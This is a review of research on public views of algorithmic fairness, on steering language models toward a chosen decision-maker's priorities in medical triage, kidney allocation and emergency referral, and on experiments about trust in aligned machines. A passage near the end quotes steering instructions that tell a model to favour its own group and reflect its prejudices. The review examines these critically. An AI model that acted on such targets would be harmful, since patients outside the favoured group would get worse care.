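Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025 (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026). Each read about an automated system for health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Some then chose from four versions of the system, ranging from one that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect.

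Most respondents chose one of the two more accurate versions: 80% for sentencing, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. Between 37% and 45% accepted the strongest favouritism. Srivastava and colleagues' respondents never had to give up accuracy for parity, which may explain why their result looks like the reverse. Hair colour is also a mild stand-in for race. Respondents might have tolerated less favouritism towards white defendants than towards brunettes, who have no history of advantage in courts or banks. The phrase "highly incorrect" gives no figure, so respondents couldn't tell how many errors they would have to accept for equality.

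Many respondents also saw accuracy as part of fairness. They called it unfair for a low-risk client to pay too much because of a wrong prediction, whatever group the client belonged to. Choosing between "accuracy" and "fairness" would then require them to separate two things they regard as one.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical training, to rate cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Before rating, participants usually learned how accurate a model could be when trained on each group alone. In one question, those accuracies were 88% and 78%, and the options were a joint model with 88% accuracy for both groups, 83% for both, or the same 88% and 78%.

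Respondents rated equal accuracy highest when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, keeping the difference had the highest average rating. It rated clearly higher than levelling both groups to the average, but its lead over raising the weaker group to the stronger group's level was less certain. This is odd, because raising one group from 78% to 88% harms nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. Respondents may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for both groups.

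The apparent cause of the gap also mattered. If the group with worse results also had less training data, respondents no longer clearly preferred keeping the gap. They seem to have accepted it more readily when the task looked harder for one group than when the developers had collected too little data. The sample is narrow, though. Of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers dropped everyone who failed to finish, rushed, or answered repeated questions inconsistently. They had collected the answers by January 2024.

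### Do people hold one criterion?

| Study | Respondents | What they judged | Favoured most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 200 online workers | which of two equally accurate algorithms discriminates more | demographic parity |
| Saxena and colleagues | 2,000 online workers | ways to divide a loan | shares in proportion to repayment rates |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 students and parents | criteria, explained in an interview | equal error rates |
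| Bosri and colleagues | 777 US residents | accuracy against favouritism | accuracy |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 mostly technical people | accuracy for two groups | equal accuracy, unless the groups seem to differ |

Individuals were fairly consistent within a task. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave the same answer about a criterion for 88% of attributes on average. The most popular criterion, however, changed from task to task. The samples also differed, so this change can't be attributed to the task alone, but the details of the questions offer likely explanations. People supported demographic parity when it involved no trade-off and they saw no good reason for groups to differ. They moved away from it when accuracy was at stake or one group seemed to be at higher risk.

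People's choices also depend on what fairness is weighed against. In Bosri and colleagues' survey, 76% of respondents in the hiring scenario and 63% in the sentencing scenario put equal treatment ahead of privacy, but 60% in the mortgage scenario put privacy first. The privacy risk was that an employee could work out whose records had been used to train the system.

Wording can change what an answer means. When Cheng and colleagues asked whether a fair algorithm should have equal rates, some participants took this to mean that equal rates were enough for fairness, others that they were necessary, and others that someone should force the algorithm to have them. Two people with the same opinion could therefore give opposite answers. A survey may also leave out the answer people would most like to give, such as having a human decide instead of an algorithm. Bosri and colleagues' respondents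 preferred a human decision-maker in three of the four scenarios.

Less is known about how people answer when the decision affects them. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. None of the five studies set out to recruit defendants, rejected borrowers or families under investigation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2022 review which found that almost all data on perceived fairness came from Western democracies.

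### Does popular support make a criterion right?

The case for following public opinion is that mathematics can show that fairness criteria conflict, but not which one to choose. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the choice should reflect the public's sense of justice, because the public lives with the results. In *The Fairness Fair*, Hosseini (2023) also wants human judgement to determine which solutions count as fair, and *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) calls fairness "fundamentally a human judgment".

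Asking the people affected also has a practical use, because they can point out burdens that designers miss. Cheng and colleagues describe a plan for school starting times in Boston that was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers overlooked families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents who couldn't change their working hours, and the plan failed for lack of support.

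*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that researchers present such surveys as only describing opinion, yet treat people as good enough judges of fairness to provide a "ground truth". Saxena and colleagues concede that people often make inconsistent and unreasoned moral judgements. People can also form opinions without relevant facts. Nobody told the workers who favoured demographic parity about its possible harms, such as the rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated, though they might have favoured it even if they had known.

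The more basic objection is that fairness criteria exist partly to protect people from majorities. If most voters were brunettes and approved of shorter sentences for brunettes, a blonde defendant would still have grounds for complaint, however large the majority. The same is true of the soldiers outvoted by the medic's unit.

This objection defeats the claim that a majority can make a criterion right, but surveys are still useful. One of the social-work students pointed out that fewer adults see children who are too young for school, so reports of abuse may be a poor guide to how much abuse there is at each age. That remark matters to the choice of criterion however many people make it, because anyone can check it against the data. Counting votes makes more sense when the remaining disagreement is about values and the people who lose under each option could reasonably accept it. Even then,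 polling bystanders is a weak substitute for asking the people who would be harmed by the errors.

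## Tests on language models: matching the priorities of a given decision-maker

A machine has to follow the priorities it is given, whoever chooses them. With a language model, this can be as simple as describing the priorities in ordinary words, without writing a utility function. For example, the description might be of a medic who sticks closely to protocol.

### Describing the decision-maker in words

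This line of work began with the triage dataset that Hu and colleagues published in 2024. Its 62 scenarios cover six decision-maker attributes: utilitarianism, protocol focus, continuing care, fairness, risk aversion (preferring a narrower range of outcomes) and moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the answers as high or low on an attribute. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded man when it learns that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Transporting the robber counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

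To steer a model, the researchers add a paragraph to its instructions that defines the attribute and asks for a high or low level of it. They also combine votes from ten answers, five given with this target paragraph and five with a paragraph asking for the opposite level. Each answer under the target paragraph adds a vote for the option it picks, and each answer under the opposite paragraph subtracts one. Suppose the target is high continuing care, but the model picks the robber in only two of its five answers and the clerk in the other three. A simple majority would unload the robber. But if the model picks the clerk all five times under the opposite paragraph, the robber has 2 votes and the clerk has 3 − 5 = −2, so the robber stays on board.

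A model given no target gives the same answers whether the researchers are testing for a high or a low level, so its average score is 50%. With the paragraph and the voting, Llama 2 13B was right 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, and Mistral 7B was right 81% and 85% of the time. Falcon 7B stayed near 50%. These are small models from 2023, but the results show that written instructions can bring some models' choices much closer to a target.

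The scores are less precise than they look. Only three scenarios test protocol focus, while 21 test utilitarianism, yet the average counts both attributes equally. The targets are also definitions rather than real people, and a real medic might disagree with the labels. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced helper has six casualties. She can treat three herself, giving them a high chance of survival and the other three a low one, or share all six with her helper, giving everyone a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first plan as risk-averse. If the chances are 90%, 10% and 50% (invented figures), both plans save three people on average, and the first makes the number of survivors more predictable. But a cautious medic might consider leaving three people with little chance the greater risk.

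Other researchers have built on this work. *DecisionFlow* (2025) reuses the six attributes as 12 targets, one high and one low for each. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applies the prompts and the weighted voting to insurance, with a separate prompt for each of three target decision-makers.

### Scoring the options and measuring the distance

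Hu and colleagues steered one attribute at a time, but real decisions involve several. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the language model score the options and leave the choice to a formula. They call the method comparative regression. The target is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each attribute. For each attribute, the model receives a definition, the scenario with all its options, and five similar scenarios with known scores. It writes a short explanation and then scores every option. A program calculates how far each option's scores, s, are from the target, t, and picks the nearest option:

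distance = √((s1 − t1)² + ... + (sk − tk)²)

Suppose a medic is treating one soldier when another arrives who would benefit more. Her target is 0.7 on continuing care and 0.7 on utilitarianism. (The figures are invented.)

| Option | Continuing care | Utilitarianism | Distance from (0.7, 0.7) | Distance from (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the current patient | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
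| Switch to the new patient | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Stabilise the current patient, then switch | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The machine stabilises the current patient first. For a colleague with a target of 0.2 and 0.8, it switches at once. It can reuse the same scores for both medics, so changing the target takes almost no further computation.

A target profile differs from a set of weights because an option can lose by scoring too high. Suppose a second medic becomes available and both soldiers can have full care, an option that scores 0.9 on both attributes. Its distance from (0.7, 0.7) is 0.28, so the machine still chooses to stabilise and switch, which has a distance of 0.22, although the new option is better on both attributes. A linear utility function with positive weights would always rank the new option higher. The distance rule suits attributes that people want in moderation,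 such as the length of an answer. For lives saved, it could match the medic's profile and still produce a decision that she would reject. Adams and colleagues note that other formulas could replace the distance rule. Their rule also gives every attribute equal weight, and they leave unequal weights to future work.

They tested the method on two collections of chatbot replies, not on triage. For 336 questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, crowd workers had judged the replies on care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, people had rated the replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The right answer was the reply whose human ratings were nearest to the target. The table shows average accuracy for 60 random targets on the first collection and 50 on the second, where picking replies at random would be right about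 half the time:

| Collection | Model | Target described in words | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Kaleido, an earlier model trained to judge how text relates to human values, did about as well as the written descriptions. An ordinary language model and a reward model trained on general human preferences, both used as baselines without information about the target, did no better than chance on average. The improvement seems to come from scoring the options, because adding worked examples to the written descriptions made little difference.

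The method does better than the other methods in every row, but it still gets 30–40% of choices wrong. Many random targets are probably almost equally far from both replies, so a small scoring error reverses the choice. More attributes also make the task harder. On HelpSteer2, the written descriptions did no better than chance when the target included all five attributes.

The worked examples came from the same collections as the test questions, so these tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations. None of the targets came from a real person. Kitware, where Adams and colleagues work, has used the approach in DARPA's triage programme. It has since added a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision, so that they need not all be weighted equally in the distance.

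### Kidney choices before and after training

A language model's choices reflect priorities even when nobody has steered it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compares people's choices about who should get a kidney with those of nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It reuses questions from the human studies, including the eight patient profiles that Freedman and colleagues built from age, drinking and general health.

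The models agreed with people about the two best-placed and the two worst-placed profiles, but often disagreed about the order of those in between. People generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' other attributes. People made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, whereas most people favoured those with more.

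The gap was widest on the hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' repeated surveys. Most models put more weight than people did on the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less on waiting time.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while for each model the figure was between 0.2% and 6% in 60 runs. When the researchers offered a coin flip, the models almost never chose it, although Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the rest. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" had little effect on most models.

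Some of these priorities depended on how the researchers asked. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in five of the 14 questions, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4o put drinking ahead of age when it could see its earlier answers, but reversed that order when it couldn't. One set of prompts is therefore not enough to establish what a model prioritises.

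The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models, which means training them further on examples, in this case 30 decisions from each of 132 people. They tested the models on ten more decisions from each person:

| Model | Two choices, before | Two choices, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
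| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Training clearly helped, but the best language model did only about as well as a decision tree, a far simpler program. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip a coin in over 75% of the decisions where the person had flipped one.

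This kind of training matches a model to a population rather than to a given decision-maker. The models' input described the two patients but not the person choosing, so a model could not reliably predict both choices when two people disagreed about the same pair. In a separate test, giving models a few of one person's decisions as examples failed to recover that person's preferences.

### Models released in 2026

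A later study by some of the same researchers did not reproduce the coin-flip result. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In the scenario, two patients need a kidney, and one has a history of smoking, drug use or heavy drinking. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history, and most of the rest chose at random. Models made the same choice as that majority only 9.4% of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it. Most configurations chose at random nearly every time.

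The models rated people's responsibility for their own harmful behaviour almost exactly as humans did (4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.42), but they rated it more unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9). Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the bad habit, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to the patient with the habit in about 20% of cases, compared with 3.2% for people.

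Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the scenario, in which the two patients differ only in a way that most models don't use to choose between them. Rewording the random option as a coin flip made no difference. But the two studies used different models as well as different questions, so comparing them can't fully separate the effects of the two. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that a clinician who sees that a model's judgment about responsibility matches her own may expect its recommendation to follow from that judgment. The study could not test whether clinicians would make this mistake, because nobody received the models' advice.

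In July 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested steering by a number instead of a character description. Their models had to decide whether to send patients in written cases to an emergency department. The target was a cost ratio, r, which says how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone unnecessarily. A decision-maker with that ratio should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency is above

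1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, with a ratio of 5, and 83% with a ratio of 1/5. So a patient with a 30% chance of an emergency should go to hospital in the first case but not in the second. The researchers asked each model for its probability and its decision in separate conversations, then worked out which ratio best explained the decisions.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash on 1,248 versions of the cases, running each model at three reasoning levels. Without a stated ratio, the models behaved as if missing an emergency was the worse error, but how much worse varied widely between models and even between reasoning levels of the same model. When the researchers stated ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, GPT-5.4 followed them closely at every reasoning level. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only with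 reasoning switched on. The two Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at the extreme ratios.

A model can follow the chosen ratio and still make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong. Yamin and colleagues found that the models were good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model puts a patient's chance of an emergency at 10% when it is really 30%, it will send her home under a ratio of 5, which is the wrong decision by the hospital's own priorities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital review a sample of its own cases and set the threshold that works best for that model. This corrects for consistent errors, as long as the link between the model's estimates and real outcomes stays stable. The hospital still has to choose a ratio, and they think no single ratio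 is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ.

### When the target is unfair to patients

Some target priorities are hard to defend in any setting. For low fairness, Hu and colleagues instruct the model to favour people from its own group and those of high social status, and to reflect "your prejudices" in its reasoning. A model that does this for a medic who favours her own unit gets the maximum score.

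Better steering can make this problem worse. Language models tend to favour options that score high on attributes such as care and fairness, and Adams and colleagues found that written descriptions had limited success in overcoming this tendency when the target was low on everything. Comparative regression was about equally accurate for high and low targets, because the language model no longer makes the choice. They present this as a reduction in bias, which it is if the aim is to match any target. But the bias it removes might have protected a soldier from another unit.

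A designer could set the fairness target to 1 regardless of the medic's own profile, but the distance rule can still favour a less fair option that matches the medic better on other attributes. Suppose one option scores 0.3 on fairness and matches the medic perfectly on two other attributes, while another scores 1 on fairness but differs from the medic by 0.5 on each of the others. The squared distances are 0.49 and 0.50, so the rule selects the unfair option. To prevent this, the designer would have to discard options with low fairness scores before measuring distances. This safeguard depends on the language model scoring fairness correctly, and it would miss a bias that shows only over many cases, such as always breaking ties in favour of the same unit.

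Hu and colleagues' instructions for low utilitarianism also let the model allocate care according to personal feelings or loyalty, so a designer who banned only the low-fairness target would still allow favouritism.

Moral desert is a harder case than loyalty to a unit, because many people think it is fair to take desert into account. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario in which a thief has more serious injuries than a person who was hurt trying to stop him. Without a target, the model treats the thief first. With a target of high moral desert, it treats the other person first because of their greater "moral merit". That choice is unfair by Hu and colleagues' definition, which rules out valuing people differently for their past actions. But the two-thirds of people who gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit might well consider it fair.

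## Controlled experiments: people working with aligned and misaligned machines

Tests on language models do not show whether alignment changes how people work with a machine. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) note in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that earlier work on human–robot teams mostly assumed that alignment is beneficial. They tested this assumption with a simulation and an experiment.

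### A search that trades health against time

In the task, a soldier searches a series of buildings for gunmen. A drone scans each building and estimates the chance that a gunman is inside. A machine then recommends entering either with or without an armoured robot, but the soldier makes the decision. The robot protects the soldier but takes time to deploy.

The person and the machine each have a weight of w on health and 1 − w on time, and their values of w may differ. In the simulation, meeting a gunman without the robot costs 10 units of health, and deploying the robot costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a gunman is d, the expected costs are:

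with the robot: 10(1 − w)

without the robot: 10wd

Deploying the robot is better when w is greater than 1/(1 + d). Someone with a weight of 0.7 on health should therefore deploy it whenever the chance of a gunman is above 43%. By the same rule, a machine that weights health and time equally would recommend deploying it only if a gunman was certain to be there.

The simulated person's trust in the machine, t, is between 0 and 1 and changes after every building. A recommendation counts as a success if, by her own weights, the recommended action turned out at least as well for her as the alternative would have. The model keeps running totals of successes, α, and failures, β, and her expected trust is α/(α + β). People differ in how strongly they react, so the amounts added to α and β vary from person to person. For example, someone with α = 6 and β = 4 has an expected trust of 0.6. If a success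 adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β, one success raises her expected trust to 0.64, while one failure lowers it to 0.5.

This model explains why misalignment matters more when the task is dangerous. Suppose the person's weight on health is 0.7 and the machine always recommends going in without the robot. If 30% of buildings contain gunmen, its advice turns out well 70% of the time, so she has little reason to distrust it, but if 70% do, its advice fails 70% of the time. In the simulations, people trusted misaligned machines at low threat levels but lost that trust at high ones.

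Perfect alignment didn't guarantee trust either. Suppose a person and a machine both put a weight of 0.95 on health, and a building has a 10% chance of containing a gunman. The expected loss is 0.5 with the robot and 0.95 without it, so the machine rightly recommends deploying the robot. But nine times out of ten there is no gunman, and the person sees only that the robot wasted time. Bhat and colleagues found that trust was generally low when both sides were extremely cautious, because the machine chose actions by their expected results, while the simulated person judged it by what actually happened.

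### Learning from someone who may simply be trusting

The machine can learn a person's weight from her decisions, but it has to allow for trust. In the model, she follows the recommendation with probability t without considering her own priorities. Otherwise she decides for herself, according to the logistic choice model. If q is the probability that she would pick the recommended action on her own, then:

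P(she follows) = t + (1 − t)·q

P(she refuses) = (1 − t)·(1 − q)

The machine uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. If she has a low weight on health, she would choose the robot on her own 20% of the time, and if she has a high weight, 90% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The machine recommends the robot, and the table shows the updated probability that her weight is high:

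| Her trust | After she follows | After she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

If she trusts the machine, it learns little when she follows its advice, because she would probably have followed it whatever her weight. A refusal is equally informative at any level of trust, because the factor 1 − t appears under both hypotheses and cancels. A machine that people trusted from the start would be slow to detect an error in its estimate of their priorities, since they would rarely refuse its advice.

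### Three machines and 24 people

Bhat and colleagues built three versions of the machine. The non-learner assumed the person's weights matched its own. The non-adaptive learner estimated her weights and used them to predict her trust and behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own fixed weights. The adaptive learner estimated her weights and adopted them as its own.

Twenty-four students at the University of Michigan each played three missions in a video game, one with each machine. The order varied, and nobody told them which machine they had. Each mission had 40 buildings, 23 of which contained gunmen, and a 25-minute limit. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds, and participants who met a gunman without it lost five points of health. After every building, participants rated their trust on a slider.

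| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the machine (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

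The differences in every row except the last are statistically significant. The non-adaptive learner estimated people's priorities but didn't act on them, and people trusted it hardly more than they trusted the machine that had learned nothing. People therefore seem to have responded to the advice itself, since they could tell how much the machine had learned about them only from its recommendations.

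Team performance combined the percentages of health and time remaining, using the weights each participant had stated before the mission. The adaptive learner had the highest average, but the differences were small compared with the variation between people. A study of 24 people could easily miss a real improvement of this size, so these results don't rule out an effect of alignment on performance.

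Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants could usually decide well without the machine, because they saw the drone's estimate and the time each option would take. They made much the same choices whichever machine they had, and the adaptive learner came to recommend those choices. If so, the number of recommendations followed rose from 28 to 36 mainly because the machine's advice changed, not because people chose differently. Participants still reported less effort and frustration with the adaptive learner, and thought they had performed better.

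Participants' lower trust in the other two machines seems reasonable, since they rejected those machines' advice about 11 or 12 times in 40. Rejecting it also limited the damage it could do to the team's score. A delegate with the wrong weights would have carried out the rejected decisions, so the performance result for a recommender may not apply to a delegate.

### When the machine starts with a good guess

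A second paper by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), reports the same 24-person study and another in which 30 students used the three machines. The machine began the 24-person study by treating every possible weight as equally likely, but began the other with an estimate based on earlier players at the same university, who tended to put health ahead of time.

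With this better starting point, the advantage of adapting disappeared. Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner, 0.71 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.72 for the adaptive learner, and participants followed 35 or 36 of 40 recommendations from each. Performance was 61.5, 60.3 and 55.8, respectively, and these differences were also not significant. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.7 compared with 4.3 out of 7).

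Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive machine harder to predict, and that people value a predictable teammate. But they had not expected this result, and it came from one of seven measures, so it may be due to chance.

They conclude that adapting the machine to each person helps only when the designer has no good estimate of people's priorities beforehand. The results fit that conclusion, though the two studies had different participants, all of them students at one university. In a more varied group, a machine set to the average could suit most people but consistently give a minority advice they don't want. The average trust score could still be high, so a designer would have to look at individual scores to notice the problem. The people in that minority would gain the most from a machine that adapts.

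### Military medics judge aligned and misaligned machines

Students who play soldiers in a game have little at stake. DARPA's In the Moment programme instead asked triage professionals whom they would delegate decisions to. Its hypothesis, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), is that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm that is aligned with them. Under the original plan, described in Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations*, the professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without knowing which was which, and then choose whom to delegate to.

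McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The researchers first measured four attributes for each participant:

- merit focus, which means giving priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, which means giving priority to patients with closer ties to one's own unit
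- concern for personal safety
- preference for searching for more casualties or staying with the current ones.

For each participant, the researchers then chose the most and least similar of the available target profiles and steered a language model towards each. The participant saw decisions from the aligned machine, the misaligned machine and a baseline with no target, and rated their trust in each.

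Trust correlated weakly with alignment, at 0.22 when the machines were aligned on a single attribute and 0.23 when they were aligned on several. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned machine or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, which may seem hard to reconcile with such a clear preference. Six invented medics show how both can be true:

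| Medic | Trust in baseline | Trust in aligned machine | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | aligned |
| Second | 30 | 40 | aligned |
| Third | 40 | 50 | aligned |
| Fourth | 50 | 60 | aligned |
| Fifth | 60 | 70 | aligned |
| Sixth | 70 | 65 | baseline |

Five of the six medics (83%) prefer the aligned machine. Yet the correlation between the type of machine and the 12 ratings is only 0.23, because the medics differ far more in their general trust in machines than in how they rate one machine relative to the other. A forced choice removes those general differences because each person compares two machines. It also ignores the size of the preference, so a one-point difference counts as much as a ten-point difference.

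The 85% is therefore not the share of decisions that medics would hand over. The first medic prefers the aligned machine but rates it only 30 out of 100, so she might well keep the decision herself if she could. The correlation, by contrast, may understate how much alignment matters to each medic, because it includes differences in how people use the rating scale.

These results also don't show whether the medics were right to trust the machine. McVay and colleagues report no measure of team performance, and the programme deliberately uses decisions with no single right answer. The researchers report that the attribute scores predicted how participants treated and evacuated patients in a virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the scores reflect more than how people answer questionnaires. Two of the eight researchers work for Kitware, which builds the algorithms, so an independent replication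 would be useful.

For patients, the attributes may matter more than the strength of the correlation. If a medic favours her own unit and prefers to delegate to a machine that does the same, her choice is evidence for DARPA's hypothesis.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, gives a similar finding in its title and also concerns decisions on which experts disagree. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trial with DARPA's methods in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from March 2026, describes the design but gives no results. Participants saw decisions that appeared to come from a lead medic with priorities similar to or different from theirs, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic.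 They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. This keeps their opinions of AI from affecting their answers, but it leaves open whether they would delegate as readily to a medic they knew was an AI system.

### Explaining the machine's priorities to the person

In these experiments, the machine's priorities either changed to fit the person or stayed fixed, and the person had to guess those priorities from the machine's behaviour. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested whether explanations help people and robots understand each other. In their game, a human commander guides three robot scouts across a map with hidden bombs. The researchers gave each commander a set of weights on four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The scouts had to infer the weights from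 which of their proposed moves the commander accepted.

The 135 participants were split into three equal groups. One saw only the proposals, another also saw a brief reason for each, and the third saw a full explanation of the benefits, the drawbacks and the scouts' current estimate of the weights. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups.

Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. By the end, the correlation was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If there were no ties, the scouts had put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. Explanations seem to have helped commanders give more useful feedback,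 much as the theory of cooperative learning would predict.

Commanders also estimated the scouts' priorities. Those who saw only proposals did not improve at this during the game, but those who saw explanations did, and full explanations worked better than brief ones.

Yet trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so people had little reason to doubt them. This agrees with Bhat and colleagues' simulations, where misalignment reduced trust only slightly when the danger was low. The researchers had also assigned the commanders their weights, and the commanders may have cared less about these than about their own. The study didn't test whether better mutual understanding improved performance on the task.

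### Robots that talk about values

A machine may also seem to share people's values because of how it talks. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) seated 17 students and researchers between two robotic heads that described pictures. One robot mentioned the value in the picture and related it to human experience, for example by saying how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you. The other commented only on visual features, such as colours. In the main task, participants chose which of two words better fitted a set of pictures, heard each robot's answer, and could then change their own.

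Most participants (82%) could tell which robot was supposed to be aware of values, and they rated it as more loyal. But they did not follow it more:

| Who disagreed with the participant | Answers the participant changed |
|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.8% |
| Only the other robot | 1.0% |
| Both robots | 22.7% |

The difference between 2.8% and 1.0% comes from only about four changed answers and is not significant. When both robots disagreed, people changed their answers in about 15 of 66 cases and took longer to decide.

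We can learn little about actual alignment from this experiment, because the researchers scripted the robots' answers in advance and neither robot knew anything about the participant's values. They also chose pictures that both words fitted about equally well, so people lost nothing by changing their minds. Still, being outnumbered had a far larger effect than the robots' talk of values. If a medic used two triage assistants built on the same language model, she might mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

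### What the measures of alignment record

These studies measure "alignment" in different ways. Bhat and colleagues' adaptive machine estimates a weight, Yuan and colleagues compare rankings of goals, and McVay and colleagues compare a machine's decisions with a medic's earlier answers. These measurements can give different results, because a machine with the wrong weight on health may still make the right recommendation at 36 of 40 buildings if the other four are the only close calls.

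In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) propose a way for a person to test a machine's alignment with as few questions as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of test environments. For the search task, a short test would have to concentrate on buildings where a small change in the weight would change the recommendation, because a machine with the wrong weight could still give the right answer for most random buildings.

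McKinlay and colleagues describe a study by Sanneman and Shah that found two components of alignment between people's goals and a machine's reward function. McKinlay and colleagues interpret the first, feature alignment, as representing people's values appropriately, and the second, policy alignment, as prioritising those values in a way that people accept. A triage machine that leaves out pain would fail on the first if the medic using it cares about pain. A machine that represents lives and limbs as she does, but makes a trade-off between them that she would reject, would fail on the second. Changing the weights on the values already in the reward function could fix the second failure but not the first.

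In work on software teams, *alignment* can mean something different. *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026) lists criteria such as whether an agent's tasks are clear and whether people know when it may act alone. A triage machine could meet all of these criteria and still rank casualties in an order the medic finds unacceptable.

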